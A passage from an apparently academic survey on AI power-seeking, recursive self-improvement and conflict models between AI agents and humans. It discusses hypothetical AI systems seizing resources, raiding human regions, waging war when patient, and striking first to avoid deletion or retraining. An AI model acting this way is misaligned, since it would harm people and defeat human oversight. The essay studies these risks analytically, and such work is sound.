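If *b* = 3 and *x* = 1, which matches the estimate of 1/3 for the whole economy, then with *a* = 1/3 the left side is 1.5 and growth fades. With *a* = 0.95, it is 20 and growth explodes. Automating research alone may therefore do little even when automating both research and production would do a great deal. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reached a similar result in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with only 5 per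 cent automation in other sectors, led to explosive growth within six years.

### How strong the feedback in AI research is now

AI companies already use their systems to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from writing all their own code, to asking chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that write and edit entire files. To represent this in the growth equations, a modeller would need to know how much each improvement speeds up the next.

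*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by multiplying three numbers. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

1. **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a system to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. So has research effort. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about 1.
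2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a doubling adds about 4.5 points.
3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the increase in research effort that one more index point brings about, and it is the least certain of the three.

Acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in human labour or computing, if the product of the three exceeds 1. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each index point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Fifteen per cent more effort eventually yields 15 per cent more efficiency, which adds about one more index point, and the cycle repeats.

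Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity actually rises by about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points.

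Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would come to only 4 per cent per point. The threshold could also be lower. One estimate they list, which counts every part of training, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. Using that estimate in their formula, with the rest unchanged, raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. The fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a doubling would not. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

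An average since early 2025 may also understate the current strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues expect each index point to help researchers more than the one before, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Use of AI in research has risen quickly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. This spending measures how much researchers use the agents, but not how much more they discover.

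The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether it sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder. Small improvements compound when the number is above 1. It can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast while it is still below 1 if people keep adding researchers and computers.

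Even a real acceleration may be brief if AI helps with only part of the work. If training a system has two stages that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only the second, total efficiency can at most double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that many observers think such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. AI systems might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Such an agent would have a great deal of know-how about AI but little more power in the sense used here.

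Better algorithms may also need more computers before they are of any use. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that progress in algorithms has so far favoured very large training runs, and they illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where T is the computing used for training. Once A exceeds T, further know-how adds nothing until T grows. An agent in that situation would have every reason to acquire more hardware.

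## Checking the result across many goals

An agent that wants to light ten lamps will build a solar panel if it has time, but that result covers only one utility function. The modeller may have picked a goal that happens to suit the panel, so showing convergence requires checking many goals.

The strictest check is whether a result holds for every possible utility function. The claim that extra resources never hurt passes this check, because the strategy-copying proof applies to all goals at once. But no such check can show that every agent will seek those resources. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* proves that whenever two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour each of them. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to gather resources.

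When there are infinitely many goals on each side, "most goals" has no clear meaning until someone assigns them weights or probabilities. A modeller can draw goals at random to represent complete ignorance about the agent, or ask which goals training is likely to produce.

### Counting what steel and tools make possible

A small example, worked out here for illustration, shows what random goals imply. An agent has *k* units of steel and can make *n* products, each from one unit. It may leave steel unused. The number of different bundles it can make is

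C(k + n, n) = (k + n)! / (k! × n!).

With two units of steel and three products (clips, rings and nails), the agent can make 10 different bundles: one with nothing in it, 3 with one item and 6 with two items. Two more units of steel would raise the number of bundles from 10 to 35. Adding a screw-cutter instead, which allows a fourth product but provides no more steel, would raise it from 10 to 15.

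If the agent's utility for each bundle is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, every bundle is equally likely to be the best one. Of the 35 bundles, 25 need the extra steel, so the best bundle needs it in 71 per cent of cases. The highest of N such utilities is N/(N + 1) on average.

| The agent has | Bundles | Best bundle needs the addition | Expected best value | Addition still worth getting at a cost of 0.1 |
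|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units, 3 products | 10 | | 0.909 | |
| 4 units, 3 products | 35 | 71% | 0.972 | 24% |
| 2 units, 4 products | 15 | 33% | 0.938 | 11% |

Most of these agents can use more steel, but only a third can use the screw-cutter. The average gains are small, 0.063 for the steel and 0.028 for the screw-cutter, because an agent that can choose among ten bundles usually finds one it values nearly as much as any other. If the agent must give up 0.1 in utility to get the steel, the share of goals for which getting it is worthwhile falls from 71 to 24 per cent.

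Independent utilities are also unrealistic. They imply that an agent's liking for three rings gives no clue to its liking for four, and that half of all agents prefer one ring to two. Most goals that people can describe have more of a pattern, and the pattern changes the answer:

- Suppose each product has a weight between 0 and 1, drawn at random, and the agent adds up the weights of everything it makes. It spends all its steel on its favourite product, so extra steel always helps, and two more units double its score. The screw-cutter helps only if screws are the favourite, which happens in one case in four.
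- Suppose instead that the agent wants a single item of its favourite kind and nothing more. This is a satiable goal, and extra steel never helps.

The share of goals that favour more steel can therefore be 0, 71 or 100 per cent, depending on how the modeller draws the goals. It also depends on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes. If every item can be red or blue, and the agent may care about the colour, there are six products instead of three. Two units of steel then allow 28 bundles and four allow 210, so the share of goals that need the extra steel rises from 71 to 87 per cent, although the agent has gained only a choice of colour.

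### POWER and the stock of tools

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses the same kind of average to define a measure called POWER. An agent moves from state to state and receives a reward in each, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by *q*. Let R(s) be the reward in state *s*, and let V(s) be the largest discounted total that the agent can collect starting there. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − q)/q) × the average of V(s) − R(s) over a distribution of reward functions.

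The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. With independent uniform rewards, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for ever or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. A state where the agent must pick one of the ten bundles at the next step and keep it for ever has a POWER of 10/11, or 0.909.

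Resources are part of the state in this measure, so "clock stopped, holding a furnace and ore" and "clock stopped, holding ore" are different states. Suppose rewards depend only on whether the clock is running. Without a furnace, the clock stays stopped and POWER is 1/2. With a furnace and ore, the agent can choose whether the clock runs, and POWER approaches 2/3 as *q* approaches 1.

A furnace without ore leaves POWER at 1/2, and so do a hundred lumps of ore without a furnace. Counting resources would rank the hundred lumps above one furnace and one lump, while measuring what the resources make reachable gives the opposite ranking. But the modeller has to solve the model before measuring what is reachable.

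If the state includes the stock and every state gets its own random reward, some agents will want to own an ingot for its own sake, and others will want to own none. Rewards should therefore depend only on the states of the regions, as in the base model, so that agents value resources only as means.

POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore start from any reward function, or any distribution of them, and rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way. They count a claim as true for "most" goals if at least as many rearrangements support it as contradict it. They prove that a state has at least as much POWER as another for most goals, in this sense, if its options include a copy of the other state's options with the states relabelled.

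In the steel example, if a goal has a single favourite among the 35 bundles, the favourite needs the extra steel in 25/35 of the goal's rearrangements. The figure of 71 per cent therefore holds whenever there is a single favourite and all rearrangements are equally likely, even if the utilities are not uniform or independent. The figure of 0.972, however, depends on how the utilities are drawn.

A state with high POWER won't necessarily attract most agents, because POWER is an average over goals. Suppose a specialised machine adds 0.5 to the score for 10 goals out of 100 and subtracts 0.01 for the other 90. It raises the average by 0.041, yet 90 per cent of the agents do better without it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they only conjecture that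 patient agents tend to accumulate resources. They point out that designers try to specify good reward functions, so not every rearrangement of a reward function is equally likely in practice.

Later work relaxed the assumption of a perfect optimiser. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, covers a range of decision-makers, including random ones and ones that learn from their environment. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake, although he later changed his mind about what the theorems apply to. Similarly, in the steel example, the share of goals that need the extra steel would rise from 71 to 97 per cent if the agent could go from two units to ten instead of four.

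### Tarsney's four definitions of power

POWER assigns a number to every state, but calculating it requires choosing a distribution of goals. Tarsney asks how much one can say without making that choice. His *random agent* maximises expected utility and has a utility function drawn from an unknown distribution. He assumes only that the distribution favours no outcome over another, gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and almost never yields an agent that values all outcomes equally.

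He gives four definitions of power, all based on the lotteries a position offers. For each definition, he asks whether a random agent choosing between two positions will choose the more powerful one. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold whatever the unknown distribution is.

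| Definition | Position A gives more power than B if | How convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strictly |
| Interiority | every lottery that B offers lies strictly inside the set that A offers | Absolutely |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Only weakly |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strictly |

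Interiority means that A widens the agent's choice in every direction, so whatever lottery the agent would have chosen in B, in A it can shift a little more probability towards an outcome it prefers. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing might widen choice in this way. He calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than those he draws for survival and information, because the assumption that such resources help with any end requires a good deal of idealisation.

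Neither version of interiority can hold in the base model. The model has no chance events, so every plan leads to a certain outcome. A lottery that gives one outcome for certain lies at a corner of the set of all lotteries, and a corner is never strictly inside any set of lotteries. The only absolute result in the table therefore doesn't apply. The agent with four units of steel has more power by inclusion than the agent with two, so a random agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose the four units.

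Relabelling lets one compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the result. Suppose one position gives the agent a clip, a ring or a nail with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Another lets it choose between chances (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for the same items. The second position has more power by permuted inclusion, because swapping "clip" and "ring" in the first position gives one of the second's options. But an agent prefers the second position only if it likes rings better than clips, and a random agent is equally likely to like clips better.

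### Why no measure of power ranks everything

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all positions can be convergent, even weakly. His proof compares two kinds of control, illustrated here as two machines in a factory with four possible products. A filter lets the agent rule out any one product and leaves the other three equally likely. A booster lets the agent raise the chance of any one product to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

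An agent that is easy to please values three of the products at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected utility is 1 with the filter and 5/6 with the booster. An agent that is hard to please values one product at 1 and the rest at 0, so it gets 1/3 from the filter and 1/2 from the booster. A random agent will almost certainly choose the filter if nearly all agents are of the first kind, and the booster if nearly all are of the second. Both distributions are compatible with his assumptions, so no ranking can predict the choice under both. With independent uniform utilities, each machine is worth 0.6 on average.

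The gaps in the ranking matter much less for near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, is almost as good.

How much an agent would risk for such power depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose success is worth about 1 and failure 0. An agent that expects 0.05 without trying should try if its chance of success is above 5 per cent, but one that expects 0.9 should try only if its chance is above 90 per cent. Tarsney adds that convergence may predict little in a world of many competing agents. In his view, no agent in such a world can hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

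### Machines that close off other options

Inclusion usually can't rank the options with and without specialised capital. Suppose the agent with two units of steel has to decide immediately whether to build a clip press. Building the press uses up one unit, and the press can then make up to four clips from each further unit. With the press, the agent can make one to four clips, one ring, one nail or nothing, which gives 7 bundles instead of 10. It gains the bundles of three and four clips but loses the five that contain two rings, two nails or a mixture of products, so neither set contains the other.

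When outcomes are certain, permuted inclusion depends only on how many of them each choice leaves possible. It favours keeping the steel, which leaves 10 bundles possible, over building the press, which leaves 7. Of the 12 bundles the agent could make in all, 2 need the press, 5 need all the steel and 5 are possible either way. If each of the 12 is equally likely to be the favourite, one agent in six should build the press.

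The result reverses when the agent is richer. With ten units of steel, it can make 286 bundles without the press and 715 with it. Building the press still rules out 21 bundles, but it makes 450 new ones possible. The press is then necessary for 61 per cent of favourites and prevents only 3 per cent.

The pattern of the goals again matters as much as the count. Return to two units of steel:

- If each agent wants as many as possible of one product and cares about nothing else, one agent in three builds the press.
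- If each agent adds up random weights, two in three build it, because an agent that likes rings somewhat better than clips will still take four clips over two rings.

The share of agents that build the press is one in six, one in three or two in three, depending on what the modeller assumes about their goals, even though the steel and the press are the same each time. A modeller who reports only one of these shares is therefore mostly reporting that assumption.

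### Gallow's shorter list

Gallow grants that an agent's goals may be random and still finds few convergent means. He assumes that no outcome is expected to be better than another, that each utility is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that utilities are independent. In any single decision between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. He finds three biases in more complex decisions:

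1. **Towards leaving less to chance.** An action with many possible outcomes averages their utilities, so its expected utility is usually middling. An action with one certain outcome is more often the best of several, and also more often the worst. This result assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution.
2. **Towards keeping its own desires.** An agent whose desires change may later choose something it doesn't now want. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent which gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has.
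3. **Towards having more choices later.** If an agent can take today's prize or wait for one of many others, today's prize is unlikely to be its favourite, so it will probably wait.

He finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources. New technology may leave more to chance, because its results are hard to predict. Having more choices later is also not the same as staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin by playing, so an agent with randomly chosen goals will probably play.

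Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely because they define outcomes differently. Tarsney treats a surviving agent as more powerful than a dead one because the survivor could do nothing and get roughly the same lottery as if it had died. Gallow thinks that realistic decisions should let the agent care about which action it took. On this view, being alive and idle is a different outcome from being dead, and two rings made with seized steel are a different outcome from two rings made with the agent's own. No option then contains another, so the proof by copying a strategy does not apply.

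In the steel example, if the 10 bundles available without acquisition and the 35 available with it are all different outcomes with independent uniform utilities, an agent's favourite outcome is one of the 35 in 78 per cent of cases. Acquiring more steel is still the likelier choice because it brings more choices later, which is Gallow's third bias. But 22 per cent of agents now have a reason to refuse free steel, whereas none did in the original count.

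Tarsney gives a similar reply. He accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake, and that no goal could then be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it. The two possibilities may cancel out, so the agent is still more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

He also answers the complaint that the value of cost-free power is trivial. Under interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position. The result therefore covers some power that isn't free, though it doesn't establish how large a risk the agent would take. Gallow makes the same point about money, noting that a billion dollars would help him but he isn't at all likely to spend his life pursuing it.

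### Goals that training is likely to produce

In a reply to comments on a draft, Gallow wrote that critics of his argument should object to how he spread probability over desires, and asked what distribution they would use instead. Thorstad thinks the argument for power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions of this sort, including some about how the agent learns and what environment it trains in. Even Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

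*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) narrows the range of goals to those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, called the "training-compatible goal set". It assumes that the agent learns a goal from this set, and proves that the agent is then likely to avoid shutting down if it faces that choice in a new situation.

In the steel example, suppose that training always gave the agent two units of steel and taught it to make two rings. Its goal must rank two rings above the other nine bundles it could make from two units, but training doesn't determine how the goal ranks the 25 bundles that need more steel. If the utilities are otherwise independent and uniform, an agent that is offered four units still wants the extra steel in 71 per cent of cases, because knowing which of the ten bundles is best gives no information about how high its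 utility is. If training also fixed the utility of two rings at 0.99, the share would fall to 22 per cent.

After real training, those 25 bundles are probably related to the first ten. An agent might learn to make as many rings as possible and always want more steel, or it might learn to make the two rings it was asked for and never want more. The training described here rewards both goals equally, so to choose between them, a modeller needs evidence about how agents generalise.

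## Adding other agents: trade, taking and defence

The agents so far have gathered steel, energy and machines unopposed. In the base model, other agents can appear only as part of a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model covers other agents only if the main agent can predict the effects of its actions in the regions where those agents live.

Suppose a farmer lives in the orchard. The agent can choose "buy", which uses up a coin and returns an apple, or "steal", which requires a ladder and returns the ladder and an apple. After a theft, the region's state becomes "farmer on guard", and stealing returns nothing. The functions Tᵢ and TRᵢ specify everything the farmer will do, and the agent knows both functions.

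This leaves out much of what makes a farmer different from a tree. The stock doesn't record ownership, so the model treats stolen and bought apples the same. The modelled farmer can react to a theft but can't foresee one. The modeller sets the height of any fence, whereas a real farmer would choose it by thinking about who might climb over. A real farmer might also learn the agent's picking technique by watching, but in the model only the agent can use the know-how in the set K.

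A fuller model gives the farmer his own stock, know-how and goal, and lets him choose actions too. If his action in region *i* is bᵢ, then

next state of region *i* = Tᵢ(aᵢ, bᵢ, sᵢ).

The agent's best strategy now depends on the farmer's, and vice versa. The modeller therefore looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Extra resources can now hurt their owner, because a neighbour who sees a battering ram in the agent's shed may attack first.

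### Whether a capable agent would trade or take

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote partly to answer people who expected powerful AI systems to treat humans well. Waser (2008) argued that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical. Hall (2007) expected powerful systems to behave ethically because they would gain from trade. Tipler (2015) argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

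They reply to Waser and Hall that an agent trades only while trading yields more than taking. They find it reasonable to assume that trade is the easiest way to get resources from humans, but only if the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Humans might be unable to stop an agent with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" from rearranging their region. If that yielded far more than trade, an agent indifferent to the region would do it.

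An agent in the base model can both trade and take. Suppose the farmer sells apples every year, and felling his trees would yield timber once. Because only the final state counts, the agent can buy apples for as long as they are useful and fell the trees just before it halts. Even after years of honest trade, the farmer would therefore have little evidence about whether the agent will fell his trees at the end.

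Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply to Tipler, about energy in space, is that the agent could take both the distant resources and the nearby ones. This reply is strong if the agent always wants more, but much weaker if its goal is satiable, because it may then get everything it wants elsewhere.

### How a harvester can endanger a region or protect it

Better technology can make an agent either more or less likely to take from humans. Two small cases show this, both involving the harvester that doubles the energy from each bit.

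In one case, the agent always wants more energy. The humans guard the bits in their region, so the agent uses 1.5 units of energy to take each one. By hand, it gets 1 unit from each bit, a net loss of 0.5. With a harvester it already owns, it gets 2 units, a net gain of 0.5. The harvester makes the region worth raiding, even if the agent built it for use elsewhere.

An agent that had to use 2 units to build the harvester just for this raid would have to take more than four bits to make a net gain. The humans' old defences were good enough only against the old technology, but the humans can protect themselves by making each bit require more than 2 units to take.

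In the other case, the agent has a satiable goal. It wants eight units of energy, has no use for a ninth, and has no deadline. Six bits lie outside the humans' region, and taking the humans' bits now requires nothing extra. Working by hand, the agent gets only six units from the six bits outside, so it must take two more bits from the humans.

If the agent can build a harvester for 2 units, it burns two of the six bits by hand and uses the energy to build the harvester. The other four bits then yield 2 units each, eight in total, which gives the agent everything it wants without touching the humans' region.

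This protection holds only if the agent has enough time. If the six bits lie in one region, where the agent can burn only one per step, the harvester plan takes seven steps: two to collect energy, one to build and four to harvest. With a deadline of six steps, the agent can reach eight units only by taking from the humans.

The harvester also removes only the agent's need to take the humans' bits. An agent that is indifferent to the humans' region could still take them and score just as well. A slight preference for leaving the region alone would prevent this. But if the agent is even slightly unsure that its meter is accurate, it could have a reason to take more, because a ninth unit makes it more likely that it really has eight. Bostrom's paperclip-maker keeps checking its count for a similar reason.

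The humans might also give the agent what it lacks. If they own a harvester, they can supply the two missing units by burning one bit, whereas the agent would burn two bits by hand. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends a similar policy to AI developers. It argues that they should satisfy an AI system's unintended preferences when this requires little of them, as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously. Doing so also must not make the system less useful or substantially risk giving it more ambitious unintended goals. The paper argues that refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. An agent that always wants more could not be satisfied this way.

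### Dividing resources between production and conflict

In the first harvester case, the cost of 1.5 units was fixed in advance. In reality, people choose how much to spend on defence, and their opponents choose how much to spend on attack. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews models in which each side divides its resources between producing things and arming itself, either to seize what others produce or to defend what it has produced.

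A *contest function* converts the two sides' arms into their chances of winning. If the sides hold G₁ and G₂ units of arms, the most common version gives side 1 the chance

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A side with twice as many arms as its opponent has a 2/3 chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 4/5 chance if *m* is 2.

Only the ratio of arms matters in this formula, so 10 units against 5 is the same as 100 against 50. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that one can equally well make the chance depend on the difference:

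p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁))).

Under the difference formula with *k* = 0.1, a side with 10 units against 5 has a 62 per cent chance of winning, while a side with 100 against 50 has a chance of over 99 per cent. The choice of formula also affects whether anyone can safely disarm. Under the ratio formula, an unarmed side always loses to an armed one, however few units its opponent has. Under the difference formula with the same *k*, it still has a 27 per cent chance against 10 units.

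In a numerical example using the ratio formula with *m* = 1, an agent and a group of humans each have 12 units of resources to divide between arms and production. Each unit put into production makes one unit of output. The two sides then contest the whole output, so each side's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the total output.

If the humans put 6 units into arms and the agent puts in G, the agent expects

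G/(G + 6) × (18 − G).

This is largest at G = 6, where it equals 6. The same is true for the humans, so in the Nash equilibrium each side puts 6 units into arms. Half of all resources go into arms, and each side gets 6 units instead of the 12 it would have had if neither had armed and each had kept its own output.

The table shows what happens in equilibrium if one changes the resources or the technology.

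| Change | Agent's arms | Humans' arms | Total output | Agent expects | Humans expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| The agent has 8 more units of resources | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| The agent has a machine that makes its production four times as efficient | 5 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Both sides have the machine | 6 | 6 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| The agent's arms are four times as effective | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

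The productive machine helps the humans more than the agent that owns it. The agent now gives up four units of output for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms less. The humans have more to seize and no better use for their own resources, so they arm more. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a side's share can fall as its productivity rises. Here the agent's share falls from a half to a third, although the agent still ends up with more than before.

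The agent's expected output would rise further, from 10 to 24, if the humans copied the machine's design, because they would then gain more from production than from arming. Sharing know-how for weapons would instead return both sides to 6. A modeller therefore needs to record whether a technology helps with production, conflict or both.

The last row can also represent an advantage for the defender. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the contest function in which one side is more likely to win when both hold equal arms. If that side wins 80 per cent of such contests, its advantage is the same as if its arms were four times as effective.

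All these numbers assume that others can take whatever anyone produces. With secure property, the agent in the third row would keep the 48 units it could make from its own resources, and the humans would keep their 12. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also point out that arming need not lead to fighting. Because war is destructive, both sides may prefer a settlement, but each still arms to bargain from a stronger position.

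Patience can make such a settlement less stable. Suppose the two sides each keep using 6 of their 12 units for arms and split the output peacefully, so each gets 6 per step. If they fight instead, the war destroys that step's output, but the winner then controls all 24 units and has nobody to arm against. Each side has an even chance of winning, so its expected output after the war is 12 per step.

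Over one step, peace is worth 6 and war is worth 0. Over two steps, both are worth 12, and over three, peace is worth 18 and war 24. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe more generally how fighting can change the two sides' positions far into the future in a way that a series of short-term settlements doesn't, so a side that cares enough about the future may choose war.

### Property rights for AI systems

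In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage would make trade with humans more valuable than war. In their model, a long future favours peace. Their argument concerns systems of roughly human ability, which could seriously threaten humans but could not be sure of winning.

They start from current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns. A system with goals of its own expects this and has a reason to strike first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, the AI system's first:

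| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI system leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

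However, courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side gains 3 units from such a trade, and the sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking. Contracts need property rights, because an AI system has no reason to earn computing time that its owner can confiscate.

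Salib and Goldstein discuss the main objection to their argument, that humans may eventually have nothing worth buying. They answer with *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI system does every job better than humans, it may gain by hiring them for jobs that would take its scarcest resource away from more valuable work. Their example is a system whose goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. It could control robots that maintain its servers, but that would use chips it needs for finding primes. Humans don't run on chips, so it hires them to do the maintenance and pays with something like a vaccine formula.

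The argument from comparative advantage fails if humans use the same resource that limits the AI system. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Capital makes the problem worse, because the system may be able to build a simple machine that maintains servers without using many chips. Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with humans can be better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking what they own.

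The result also depends on the assumption that the winner of an attack gets 5,000 and nothing more. If the winner could also use the captured machines to produce 3 units or more per step, the gains from trade would never catch up with those from attacking. That assumption is why a patient agent does better by trading in this model but by going to war in the earlier example.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each step of delay multiplies the value of a gain by *q*, endless trade is worth at most 3/(1 − *q*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is above 0.9994. With *q* = 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of trades can reach 5,000.

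Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. If one side attacks, the other gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trading, so mutual attack is still a Nash equilibrium. If endless trade is worth 6,000, a side should choose it only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. Rights that raise the value of trade therefore make peace easier to sustain, but don't guarantee it.

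For peaceful trade to last, the two sides must also not both know which trade will be the last. If they did, each would attack at that point. Expecting this, each would have a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein accept this argument and think it plausible to treat the game as indefinite.

The evidence offered for the idea that trade reduces conflict comes from studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could replace the other with machines.

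Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that humans have. They think rights to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private would make humans less safe. Self-improvement could suddenly change the payoffs, and unrestricted copying could let AI systems vastly outnumber humans. Privacy could hide new capabilities, and conflict is more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. In terms of resources, they would let an AI system own capital but restrict how it acquires and conceals know-how.

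### Copying a rival's methods

Humans might also protect their position by adopting the methods that make a rival strong. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes the assumption that, for any strategy an AI system with different goals from ours could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would bring it a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence the group can use for whatever it wants. "Stealing" here means copying, as in games where one player adopts another's winning strategy.

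The assumption is plausible when capital and know-how serve any goal. Suppose humans own 90 harvesters and a rival AI system owns 10. If both reinvest everything, both stocks grow by 62 per cent per step, and the humans still own 90 per cent after any number of steps. The turnpike theorem supports this, since agents with different final goals may build the same machines until near the end.

A small difference in methods can undo it. If the humans' stock grows by only 50 per cent per step, their share falls to 66 per cent after 20 steps and to 29 per cent after 40. If they copy the rival's method after 10 steps, their share stops falling at 81 per cent. So they lose part of their influence once if they copy late, but eventually lose nearly all of it if they never copy.

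Secret know-how causes this failure. The humans can't add a technique to their own set K if the rival never reveals it, and they may not be able to work out how its factories run just by seeing them. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, added that humans may be unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy even if they can observe it. Christiano expects the humans to have their own AI systems, which would know as much as the rival's about what resources are useful. The assumption therefore requires that humans can build AI systems that are as capable as the rival's and willing to work for them.

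Dai doubted that such systems could compete if they also deferred to their users' short-term wishes, because users make mistakes that a rival could exploit. Christiano replied that the relevant wish is broad, such as to gain flexible influence and stay in control of it. He shared the worry that people might hand their resources to an AI system with other goals because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

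Specialised capital breaks the assumption in a different way. Suppose the fastest-growing machine is a press that can make only paperclips and more presses. Humans could copy it and keep 90 per cent of all presses, but they would have no use for them. They would have a similar problem with a machine that poisoned its surroundings. A rival indifferent to those surroundings could use the machine freely, while humans would have to accept the damage or grow more slowly.

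Know-how can be specialised too. An AI system may be better at raising a company's profits than at making its customers' lives go well, because profits are easier to measure. If everyone used copies of that system, people who cared mainly about profits would gain influence over those who cared about something harder to measure.

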